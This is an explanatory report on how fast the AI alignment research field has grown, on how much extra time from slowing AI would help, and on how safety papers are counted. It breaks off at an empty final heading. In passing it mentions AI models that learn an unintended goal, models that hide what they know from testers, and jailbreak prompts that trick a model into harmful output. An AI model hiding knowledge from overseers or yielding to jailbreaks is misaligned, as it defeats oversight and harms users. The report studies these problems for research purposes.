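# The growth of the alignment research field and what it could do with extra time

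## What does it mean to say that a research field can use extra time?

AI alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the purpose they really want. The field, with its own organisations, funders and training courses, is much younger and still fairly small. In 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies began to speak in favour of slowing AI down so that alignment research could catch up, which revived an old argument about what the researchers would do with the extra time.

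Much of the work is concrete. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people preferred. Other researchers study how training goes wrong, for example by building agents that appear to learn one goal but have learned another, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. An agent that always finds its reward at the right-hand end of a game level may learn to run right, and nobody notices until the reward moves. Others work on scalable oversight, which *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) describes as the problem of supervising AI whose output people can no longer judge for themselves, such as a program too long for any reviewer to read.

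The meaning of "intend" is less settled. A system could follow a person's instructions, or serve that person's intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these can differ. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* takes this list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. In practice, most researchers work on something narrower. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current research deals with behaviour because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, and much of it uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

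### The field and its neighbours

Technical AI safety is a wider category than alignment research, and most headcounts use it. It includes alignment research and nearby technical work such as interpretability, which examines the inner workings of a model, and safety evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do. Non-technical AI safety covers policy, governance, forecasting and advocacy aimed at the risks of advanced AI. A headline figure for "the AI safety field" may count only the technical side or both. By 2025, rough counts put almost as many people on the non-technical side as on the technical side, so including both nearly doubles the figure. An extra year of a policy analyst's time doesn't directly advance alignment research, though it may well affect whether anyone acts on the results.

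The categories within the technical part also overlap. The Singapore document treats robustness, meaning that a system keeps behaving as intended when given unfamiliar or hostile inputs, as separate from alignment but closely related to it. Its example is the jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into producing harmful text against its developer's wishes. But a jailbroken model is also failing to behave as intended, so under the working definition a jailbreak researcher could be counted as working on either robustness or alignment.

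Any count of alignment researchers also depends on many small decisions about whom to include, and the purpose of the research can make these decisions harder. In a November 2022 post on how people worried about AI should spend their effort, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez classed papers on goal misgeneralisation as a way of "buying time", because they expected such papers to help mainly by convincing AI companies that alignment is hard. Most people counting alignment researchers would still have included those who wrote the papers.

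### Why some people want delay

The argument for delay starts from the idea that progress on safety takes time, and that developers who have too little time at one stage may build a next stage they cannot control (Carlsmith, 2026, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*). Joe Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic, but the paper gives only his own views. He distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Delay is a form of capability restraint, and its value for alignment depends on how much safety progress people make while it lasts.

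The chief executive of Carlsmith's employer, Anthropic, has since taken up a version of the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He thinks a pause in 2023, when campaigners first asked for one, would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He finds current models far more instructive, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. This is the judgement of one executive, who has a commercial stake in who slows down and how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that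 Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei wrote, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He also reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably to Amodei.

Others who want delay think a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

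Everyone in this dispute is talking about more time than the milder proposed measures would provide. An extra year here means one more calendar year before AI arrives that is powerful enough to cause catastrophe if misaligned. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's own 14-day trial period would delay it by about two weeks, if the company kept to it throughout. Delaying one pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are medians from a forecasting model with very wide ranges, so they show only the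 rough scale of the delays.

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) divides plans for gaining extra time into two kinds. In the first, governments agree to a global pause, which might last decades. In the second, there is no such agreement, and the leading companies that take alignment seriously stop shortly before superintelligence and use whatever lead they have, perhaps two to six months, for alignment research with the most advanced AI available. A year falls between these two lengths and doesn't fit either kind of plan well.

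### Units of effort

Counting people is a poor way to measure effort because many researchers work on safety only part time. The usual alternative is to count full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or two people working half time. One person working full time for a year contributes one person-year, and a field's cumulative effort is the total person-years it has received up to a given date. For example, a hypothetical field with 100 FTEs in its first year, 150 in its second and 200 in its third would have a cumulative effort of 450 person-years at the end of the third year.

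These units treat every researcher's year as equal, which few people in the field believe. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. This was an impression without data behind it, but if it is even roughly right, a field could double its person-years by recruiting and learn very little more than before.

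Absorptive capacity is the amount of additional time, money or labour that a field can turn into useful research. It can differ from one input to another. A laboratory with a long queue of planned experiments and no spare supervisor could use another year well, but it could do little with ten recruits next month because nobody would be free to supervise them. Capacity also differs because some research is serial, meaning that one step has to finish before the next can start, so extra people do not speed it up.

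### From a year to a smaller risk

Any claim about the value of an extra year assumes that total research effort is the number of researchers multiplied by the time they have, that this effort produces findings, and that those findings reduce risk if developers use them.

Suppose a delay gives ten newcomers a year to work out whether an AI model is hiding what it knows from its testers. None of them has run a safety project before, and the two experienced researchers who could guide them already have full groups. The newcomers spend most of the year discovering which experiments were not worth running, so perhaps two of their ten person-years are useful.

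Even with good supervisors, the group could use its ten person-years and have no finding if it lacked a question that an experiment could answer. The experiments might run smoothly, but if nobody has worked out what would distinguish a model that conceals a fact from one that never learned it, every result will be consistent with both explanations.

Suppose instead that somebody does have the right idea, and by December the group has a test that works but adds three weeks to every release. People at the company closest to building dangerous AI read the paper and admire it, but the company does not run the test, so the risk stays the same.

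Some proposals for gaining time would also change how many people work on alignment. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops its capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products, which would add people to alignment research. By contrast, Larsen and colleagues wanted roughly half of alignment researchers to work on buying time, and conceded that less alignment research would get done in the meantime. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, and places much of his hope in AI that does alignment research, but he adds that the amount of time available would still matter if AI did the research.

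The form of a delay affects what researchers can find. Carlsmith warns that a strict halt to nearly all AI development, if concerned only with stopping progress, can fail to make room for the alignment research it was supposed to allow. He thinks one of the hard parts is writing rules that permit this research while forbidding AI progress.

Adoption is hard to predict. In 2022, Larsen and colleagues estimated that each of a published set of alignment measures had about a 20% chance of being used if OpenAI or DeepMind built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) within a few years. That was a guess about the companies as they were then. Amodei (2026) is more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and he thinks competition for staff pushes companies to copy responsible practices.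 Even full adoption might leave a good deal of risk. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites recent arguments that AI systems that are safe individually can still undermine social institutions when companies deploy them at scale. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says it is contested whether aligning AI systems with human values would avert the catastrophes people fear.

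### The two claims

Larsen and colleagues set out the case for extra time in full. They argue that a researcher who helps to delay advanced AI by a year gives everybody in the field another year to work, including the few people whose work matters most, while a researcher who spends that year on alignment adds only one person's year.

They also thought the timing was favourable, because a year added at the end comes when the field is largest and knows the most, and when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. It also gives serial work more time and comes with AI assistants, which they thought might make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. They noted that these advantages depend on the kind of delay. If a company halts because a test has just exposed a dangerous model, the time gained has all of them, whereas a general slowing of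 the field years earlier brings neither the assistants nor the knowledge of what the final systems will look like. They stated their assumptions, including that alignment is hard and that general AI was probably 5 to 15 years away.

The opposing claim is that the field cannot turn the year into progress. Katja Grace's *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) includes two versions of this claim among its objections to delay. One is that safety work may go best just before the dangerous system exists, so developers should get as close as they can before stopping. The other is that safety work done ahead of time may be nearly useless, so delay would do no harm but achieve little. Some critics of a pause go further and expect it to make alignment research worse, because without new models to experiment on, researchers would fall back on plausible theories that nothing could refute.

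Ngo raises a different doubt, about the field itself, in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. He grants that climate activists did well at getting money into renewable energy, but thinks alignment research is much harder to accelerate, because its measures of success are much less clear and funding is less of a bottleneck. The price of a solar panel is easy to check, and a firm with more money can build more panels, whereas there is no agreed way to value alignment findings.

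Both sides can accept that an extra year in 2015 would have been worth less than one spent next to very capable systems. Amodei, who wants the extra time now, uses much the same reasoning against a pause in 2023. The two sides disagree about whether, when that later year comes, the field will have enough people able to lead projects, enough questions that experiments can settle, and companies willing to act on the answers. Donors have not waited for this disagreement to be resolved. Herd and cousin_it (2026) observed in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* that substantial money was going both to alignment and to slowing AI down in November 2026.

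The field's past offers some evidence here, because it has already had to absorb many newcomers. If findings grew as fast as the number of researchers, that counts against the sceptics. Slower growth in findings would help their case less than it might seem, because time partly eases a shortage of supervisors, as some of last year's newcomers become able to supervise within a year.

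## How many people work on alignment, and how fast has the number grown?

Stephen McAleese has made the two most detailed counts of the field. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers working full time. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents (FTEs), or 1,100 in total. Several later estimates adjust one of these figures.

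He uses "AI safety" and "AI alignment" interchangeably for work that reduces the existential risk from advanced AI, so his technical figure counts everyone in technical AI safety. Excluding the organisations that his 2025 list categorises as interpretability, evaluations, AI security or forecasting lowers the technical total to about 350, the closest the list comes to a count of people doing alignment research in the narrow sense. This estimate is crude because the list gives each organisation only one category. For example, it excludes all 40 of Anthropic's people as interpretability researchers, including any who work on oversight or training.

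### How McAleese counted

For the 2022 count, he listed organisations and estimated how many full-time researchers each one had. The best evidence was a web page naming the research staff, but he also asked people who worked at the organisations, collected authors' names from papers and posts, and used LinkedIn. The technical list came to 277 researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. He got the ends of the range by adding up the lowest and highest plausible figures for every entry, so the true number could be near either end only if most of his estimates were wrong in the same direction. The range doesn't account for organisations missing from the list, and he warned that the true figures could be higher for that reason.

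The largest entry in 2022 was a group of 80 "other" people, including independent researchers, PhD students and participants in research programmes. He found them by looking up everyone who had recently written on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers post their work, and thought the real number could be anywhere from 15 to 150. The next largest entries were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a university research centre, with 25 people, DeepMind and OpenAI with 20 each, and Anthropic with 15.

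The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations with 629 FTEs, or 67 organisations with 604 FTEs after excluding three that had closed. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" at its number of FTEs. The largest entries were the UK's AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities (31), Google DeepMind and Apart Research (30 each) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29). OpenAI had 15. Of the 70 organisations, 43 had five people or fewer, or were single university groups of up to ten.

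To measure growth, he fitted the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025 to an exponential curve, which rises by a constant percentage each year. The fit gave 21% a year for technical FTEs and 24% a year for technical organisations.

The non-technical figures are weaker. Going from 100 to 500 people in three years would mean growth of about 70% a year, but much of the rise comes from counting more generously. In 2022, after readers objected that his first figures were too high, McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at 4 researchers. In 2025 he put it at 25, and a member of its staff replied that perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant. The 2025 count also includes 50 people at the European AI Office, which did not exist at the time of the first count. McAleese estimates non-technical growth at about 30% a year, based on a straight-line fit, but a straight line adds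 the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth falls over time.

### Whom the list misses

Readers of the 2025 count mostly thought it was too low, and several were surprised by how few people it included from AI companies. One believed that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese replied that he had counted teams working full time on safety, judging partly by their published research, and might have underestimated companies that were growing quickly. He added that his method misses the many employees who work on safety some of the time.

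A much larger figure for the companies appeared in March 2026 in Parmy Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese had counted 85 at the first three and none at xAI. Olson's count came about six months later, but hiring can hardly explain a fourfold difference. More likely, the two counts define safety work differently. Mentat notes that the column does not define a safety role, and that alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, content moderation and policy are different jobs. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had found 15. If all 373 did technical safety research, McAleese's total would rise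 from 604 to about 890. Some of them surely do other work, so the correction for the companies should be smaller.

The list also leaves out people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as working on AI safety. A researcher at CHAI pointed out that many academics fall into this group, that the list omitted Chinese institutes, and that CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs rather than the 10 McAleese listed. McAleese agreed with the general point. A researcher who splits the week between ordinary work on language models and new alignment methods would not appear in his count.

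Estimates by Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, give some evidence of how large the academic omission might be. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) combined three methods to estimate the field's size at the end of 2022. He got a mean of 196 technical FTEs from a database of organisations, 580 by adapting Gavin Leech's estimate of what share of academic computer science is relevant, and 267 by slightly adjusting McAleese's own 2022 figures. The method most focused on universities thus gave two to three times as many people as the two that counted by organisation, although its 90% interval ran from 125 to 1,848.

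Hilton's published estimate was about 400 people, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. He spent about two days on the work. His estimate agrees closely with McAleese's first count, but it drew on McAleese's figures, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the two were independent. Hilton's previous estimate was 300. He attributed the increase to better estimating rather than a notable change in the field, so the two figures should not be treated as evidence of growth.

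Some entries in the 2025 list are too high. It includes 20 people at MATS, a fellowship programme, and 18 at Constellation, which also runs programmes for researchers, and some of these staff organise research rather than do it. Apart Research at first appeared twice, with 10 and 40 people, until a reader asked whether one row counted hackathon volunteers. McAleese said it was a mistake, and the list now has a single row with 30. However, the list omits most independent researchers, because it has no equivalent of the 80 "other" people counted in 2022.

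### The early years

One reader who was around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI that year, whereas McAleese's model gives about 50. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high, explaining that the model assumes every organisation has always had its present staff. Google DeepMind, for example, opened in 2010 and has 30 safety researchers in the 2025 list, so the model gives it 30 in every year from 2010 onwards.

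This affects many years besides 2015. The first column of figures below gives estimates that people made at the time or from memory. The second gives the number of FTEs in McAleese's 2025 list at organisations that had opened by each year and had not yet closed.

| Year | Estimates from the time or from memory | 2025 list, projected back |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | at most 30 | 56 |
| 2017 | about 30 | 110 |
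| 2020 | about 50 | 154 |
| 2021 | fewer than 100 | 264 |
| 2022 | 100 to 277 | 386 |
| 2025 | | 604 |

Most of the older estimates come from a list in McAleese's 2022 post. The figure for 2020 appeared in a Vox article and the one for 2021 in a presentation. The figure for 2017 comes from Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who wrote in 2022 that the field had grown from about 30 people to about 100, in roughly ten groups of ten. These estimates came with little explanation and probably used narrower definitions than McAleese's. But the projected figures for 2017 to 2021 are two to four times as high, and that gap is probably too large for definitions alone to explain. The projected total nearly doubles in 2016, from 56 to 108, because five organisations enter the list that year at the size they had nine years later.

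The same assumption makes growth look slower than it was, because it raises the estimates for early years but not the one for 2025. In his 2022 post, McAleese instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from nothing. His fitted curve rose by 28% a year, and he expected it to reach 1,000 technical researchers by 2028. By 2025 the field had 604 people, more than the 484 he had projected, but the new fit gave a lower growth rate of 21%. Most of that drop probably comes from the change of assumption.

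If a model gives every organisation a fixed size, the total can rise only when a new one opens, and it doesn't reflect hiring or departures at existing organisations. McAleese's own estimates for Anthropic rose from 15 in 2022 to 40 in 2025, but the 2025 model gives it 40 from its founding in 2021. The model also gives OpenAI 15 in every year from 2016 on. Yet nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by August 2024, according to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024).

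For this reason, the apparent slowdown at the end of the series deserves little weight. Projected back, the list has 522 people in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 604 in 2025, growth of 11% and then 4%. One reader thought the curve was starting to flatten. McAleese replied that he had compiled the data in September 2025, before all of the year's new organisations had appeared. That can explain the slower growth in 2025 but not in 2024. However, new groups are often small and hard to find in their first year, and the data don't show hiring at older ones, so the flattening may come entirely from the method.

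### How fast has the field grown?

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point.

| Start | End | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in 2015 (a reader's memory) | 600 in 2025 | 35% | 2.3 years |
| 50 in 2015 (2025 model) | 600 in 2025 | 28% | 2.8 years |
| 30 in 2017 (Todd) | 100 in 2022 (Todd) | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 300 in 2022 (McAleese) | 600 in 2025 (McAleese) | 26% | 3.0 years |
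| Curve fitted to 2010–2025 | | 21% | 3.6 years |
| 386 in 2022 (2025 list, projected back) | 604 in 2025 | 16% | 4.6 years |

Even rounding matters. McAleese's exact totals of 277 and 604 give 30% a year, against 26% for the rounded ones.

The 35% figure comes from comparing one person's memory of a small community with another person's much broader list, so part of the growth is a change in who was counted. The 16% figure is too low because it was calculated as if organisations had as many staff in 2022 as in 2025. The most useful figures are 26% and 27%, because one person made both estimates in each case. However, Todd was working from rough impressions, and McAleese changed his list between counts.

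Of the 604 people counted in 2025, about 220 were at organisations McAleese had named in 2022, when he counted 197 people there. About 240 were at organisations that opened later, such as METR and the AI Security Institute. The remaining 140 or so were at groups that existed in 2022 but that he had not named among the technical organisations, including the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Some of their members may have been among the 80 "other" people in the first count. Those he missed altogether make growth since 2022 look too fast. But the 2025 list leaves out most independent researchers, who were in the first count, and that makes growth look too slow. The two errors are probably of similar size, so 26% may be about right.

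Organisations that already existed in 2022 have since added only about 25 people between them, all at Apart Research. If the list is right, the field grew through new organisations while the older ones barely grew. That is hard to believe of Google DeepMind or of CHAI, which fell from 25 people to 10 in the list, although one of its own researchers put it at 18. This suggests that the estimates for older organisations are too low.

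Another reader went further, arguing that the revisions suggest the present count is 50 to 100% too low. In 2022 McAleese had estimated that the technical field had fewer than 50 people in 2016, and in 2025 he raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader reasoned that if each new count includes people whom earlier counts missed, the present one must be missing people too. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations, but that the fixed-size assumption had also raised the figures for earlier years. His answer weakens the argument, because the groups he had overlooked add at most 140 people to the 2022 count of 277, or about 50%, even if none of their members were already among the 80. Overlooked organisations can therefore support at most roughly the low end of the reader's range. An undercount of 100% would also require many uncounted people at the companies and in universities,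 and there are independent reasons to expect some.

If every count missed the same share of the field, the growth rate would be unaffected. Actual growth would be higher than these figures only if the uncounted part of the field had grown faster than the rest. That is plausible for university researchers, many of whom took up language models after 2022. McAleese suspected in early 2024 that academic work on safety was growing faster than the newer specialist organisations.

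### Figures for 2026

In the spring of 2026, people who study hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable count for that year. The available figures are adjusted from the 2025 count. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular in the field, assumed continued exponential growth and estimated about 1,400 FTEs, technical and non-technical combined. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, replied that this was probably too low. He thought the 2025 count had missed staff at the AI companies and academics doing relevant research, and he did not trust the model behind it. He was speaking for himself and had no better estimate.

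In the 80,000 Hours article *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) called 1,100 a likely undercount because it includes only organisations that openly present themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi estimated that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from very powerful AI. The article does not show how this estimate was calculated. The estimate also covers work on policy, advocacy and the misuse of AI, so it does not contradict a technical count of about a thousand.

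Newcomers make a count for 2026 even harder. Fellowship programmes expected more than 2,000 people to finish during the year, and counting each fellow for a few months would give a total several hundred FTEs higher than counting fellows only once they had jobs.

### Comparison with capabilities research

The growth of safety research matters partly in relation to the growth of capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. One reader of McAleese's 2025 count estimated that the capabilities field was growing 30 to 40% a year, well above the 21% for technical safety. The reader cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, said other companies had more than tripled in size, and noted that the number of machine learning papers doubled roughly every two years. Doubling every two years is growth of 41% a year, close to the reader's estimate. OpenAI's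 growth is nearly 80% a year, about twice the reader's upper figure.

Company headcounts are a poor measure of capabilities research. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees in 2023 and that OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 between February and the end of that year, but those totals include salespeople, lawyers and safety teams. Wider measures of the AI workforce have a similar fault. They often lump together roles that need different levels of skill, according to *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

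Estimates of the size of the capabilities field vary even more. Todd put it at over 100,000 researchers in 2022. McAleese thought the number was far lower, because he would count only people who push the most advanced systems forward.

If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, safety's share would halve in a little over six years. If safety staff grew by 26% instead, halving would take ten years, and if both grew by 30%, the share would not change. Capabilities research very probably employs many times more people, but these figures are too rough to show whether the gap is widening.

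### Comparison with other large projects

In a reply to readers, McAleese also suggested how many people might be enough by listing the sizes of other technical projects: about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project, about 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, about 2,000 engineers and scientists for the ITER fusion experiment, and about 3,000 researchers on site at CERN. He concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. The alignment field was perhaps a quarter of that size in 2025.

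The figures are not very reliable. McAleese got them from ChatGPT with web search, and it is unclear whether they count the people in a project's busiest year, the average over its life or everyone who ever took part. For the Human Genome Project, which ran for thirteen years, the difference could be several-fold. The choice of projects matters even more. McAleese mentioned that the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people and that Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. The genome project's researchers also knew what a finished sequence would look like and could divide the work among some twenty centres, whereas alignment researchers do not agree on what a solution would be. Another reader thought having too few people was much worse than having too many, and would not have settled for a few thousand.

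Qureshi makes a different comparison, to the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. By these figures, AI safety is small compared with other causes, but most of those employees are not researchers, so the comparison is little help in estimating how many researchers alignment needs.

### A defensible range

McAleese's 600 technical FTEs is a sensible lower bound for 2025, because the likely omissions at the companies and universities are larger than the likely overcounts. Replacing his company figures with Olson's gives about 890, and applying the reader's correction of 50 to 100% gives 900 to 1,200. A range of 600 to 1,200 covers these adjustments, and about 900 is a reasonable single estimate. If the people McAleese missed do the same mix of work as those he listed, about 350 to 700 of the 600 to 1,200 were doing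 alignment research in the narrow sense. Another year of 20 to 30% growth would bring the technical total to between 700 and 1,600 in 2026.

The number of people working on alignment has most likely grown by 20 to 30% a year since about 2017, which means it doubles every two and a half to four years. Before that, the field had only a few dozen people, so a single new university group could change the annual growth rate by ten percentage points or more.

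## Has research output grown along with the field?

The number of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences has grown much faster than the number of safety researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* gives yearly figures for three of these conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to sort every accepted paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: safety (mainly the misalignment of advanced AI); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

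| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

From 2022 to 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's count of technical staff roughly doubled. Accepted papers of all kinds at the conferences rose only about two and a half times. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that five AI conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, or 26% a year, which is about the same as the best estimate of growth in safety staff. If safety papers had only kept pace with staff, their share of conference papers would have stayed roughly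 constant.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) found a similar rise at ten conferences, from 34 narrowly defined safety papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Both counts used DeepSeek language models to sort papers into nearly the same four classes, so they may share some errors. Silva checked the labels with a model from another family, and the two models agreed on 98% of papers when separating safety and ethics from everything else. They agreed less on whether safety or ethics was a main aim of a paper or a side note, so the totals are less certain than the trend.

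Figures for the years before 2019 are less complete. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, found that publications had risen every year since 2016. Many were on safe reinforcement learning, which tries to stop an agent from doing damage while it learns by trial and error. For alignment in the narrower sense, Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) counted fewer than 20 articles in 2017 and more than 400 a year by 2022. Part of that rise probably reflects the opening of a new outlet, the Alignment Forum, in 2018. An apparent decline in alignment preprints in the same study was caused by how the team collected them.

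Counts of conference papers leave out most writing on alignment. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers who responded said they mainly shared their work on the Alignment Forum.

### How the definition changes the total

The largest totals come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023. Newer figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply roughly 56,000 for 2019 to 2024, since the 11,829 articles with American authors made up 21% of the total. If the 600 or so technical researchers in McAleese's count had written all 56,000, each would have published about 15 articles a year.

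Most of the people who wrote these articles would not appear in any headcount of the field. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. The definition covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and much of the research on how people and AI systems work together. An engineer who gets a car's cameras to recognise pedestrians in fog would therefore count as doing safety research. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch ranks eighth among companies in ETO's figures, while neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

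ETO found the articles with a classifier. CSET staff labelled a sample by hand, and ETO used some of those labels to choose simple rules, many based on keywords, that were right at least 74% of the time. ETO then labelled a much larger set of articles with these rules and trained the classifier on them. ETO warns that the classifier produces some false positives.

Under the broad definition, ETO's total rose 312% between 2018 and 2023, or about 33% a year, only somewhat faster than the headcount. ETO's earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, found almost the same growth. In both editions, safety made up about 2% of all AI research. So over much the same period, safety's share of AI research either stayed flat or grew severalfold, depending on how safety is defined and whether the count covers all AI articles or only leading conferences.

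Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, tracks another broad category, "responsible AI". Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found 992 such papers at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. The *AI Index Report 2026* lists privacy, fairness and environmental sustainability among the concerns of responsible AI.

The number of papers that count as safety research depends heavily on the definition. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and passed a language model's check. This left 2,874 papers purely about safety, which they defined to include robustness. In the ten-conference set, Silva found 1,882 of the papers they had classed as safety and compared the labels. Only 27% counted as safety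 under the narrow definition. Another 31% were classed as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, often because they used words such as "safe" or "conservative" in a technical sense that has little to do with advanced AI.

Keyword searches also miss papers. Silva's first pass flagged 3,172 possible safety papers, but only about 680 of them matched papers in Roytburg and Miller's set. Some of the gap arose because Roytburg and Miller had no data for NeurIPS or ICML in 2025, but many of the other missing papers probably used words that were not on the keyword list. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* searched title keywords and company websites, and a reader sent in a list of papers that both searches had missed.

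The narrow definition probably exaggerates growth, because Silva's rules class attacks on a chatbot as safety but attacks on an image classifier as reliability. A researcher who spent 2021 fooling image classifiers and 2024 jailbreaking chatbots would enter the count without much change of subject. The count rose from 101 papers in 2023 to 370 in 2024, just after language models had spread throughout machine learning, so some of the increase is likely to be existing lines of research applied to a new kind of model.

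### Output per researcher

Dividing all the safety papers at the three conferences by McAleese's headcounts gives about 0.17 papers per person in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025. This sevenfold rise is misleading as a measure of productivity, because most of the papers came from people he did not count. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* checked each paper for a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. It found such a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text it could retrieve.

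Those linked papers make a fairer comparison. According to estimates from the time, the field had about 30 people in 2017 and 50 in 2020, so 5 papers in 2019 is roughly one for every eight people. If the field grew by another 26% from McAleese's estimate of 604 people, it had about 760 in 2026. The 150 papers so far that year would then be about one for every five people, with NeurIPS still to come.

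These figures are uncertain. One more paper in 2019 would have raised that year's rate by a fifth, and the linked papers include work by academics who received a grant from a safety funder but were never in the headcount. The early headcounts were also probably narrower than McAleese's, but correcting for that would lower the 2019 rate and make the rise steeper. Papers per person in the dedicated field have probably not fallen, which is some evidence that the field can add people without each one producing less.

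Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the AI companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* warns that its Google DeepMind data come from an index of papers, while its OpenAI and Anthropic data come from posts on the companies' websites, where the bar for inclusion is different.

In 2022 McAleese expected output to grow in step with the number of researchers. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* relies on Lotka's law, a formula for how unevenly researchers publish. If C people publish one article each, then C divided by Xⁿ people publish X articles. With n at 2.3, which fitted the Alignment Forum best, 80 people with one post each implies about 16 with two and 6 with three. Doubling C doubles each group, and so the total number of posts. But this holds only if n stays the same as the field grows, and assuming that is close to assuming that output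 grows in step with the field. McAleese also cautioned that more posts need not mean faster progress, particularly if researchers cannot split the large problems into parts.

### Do more papers mean more progress?

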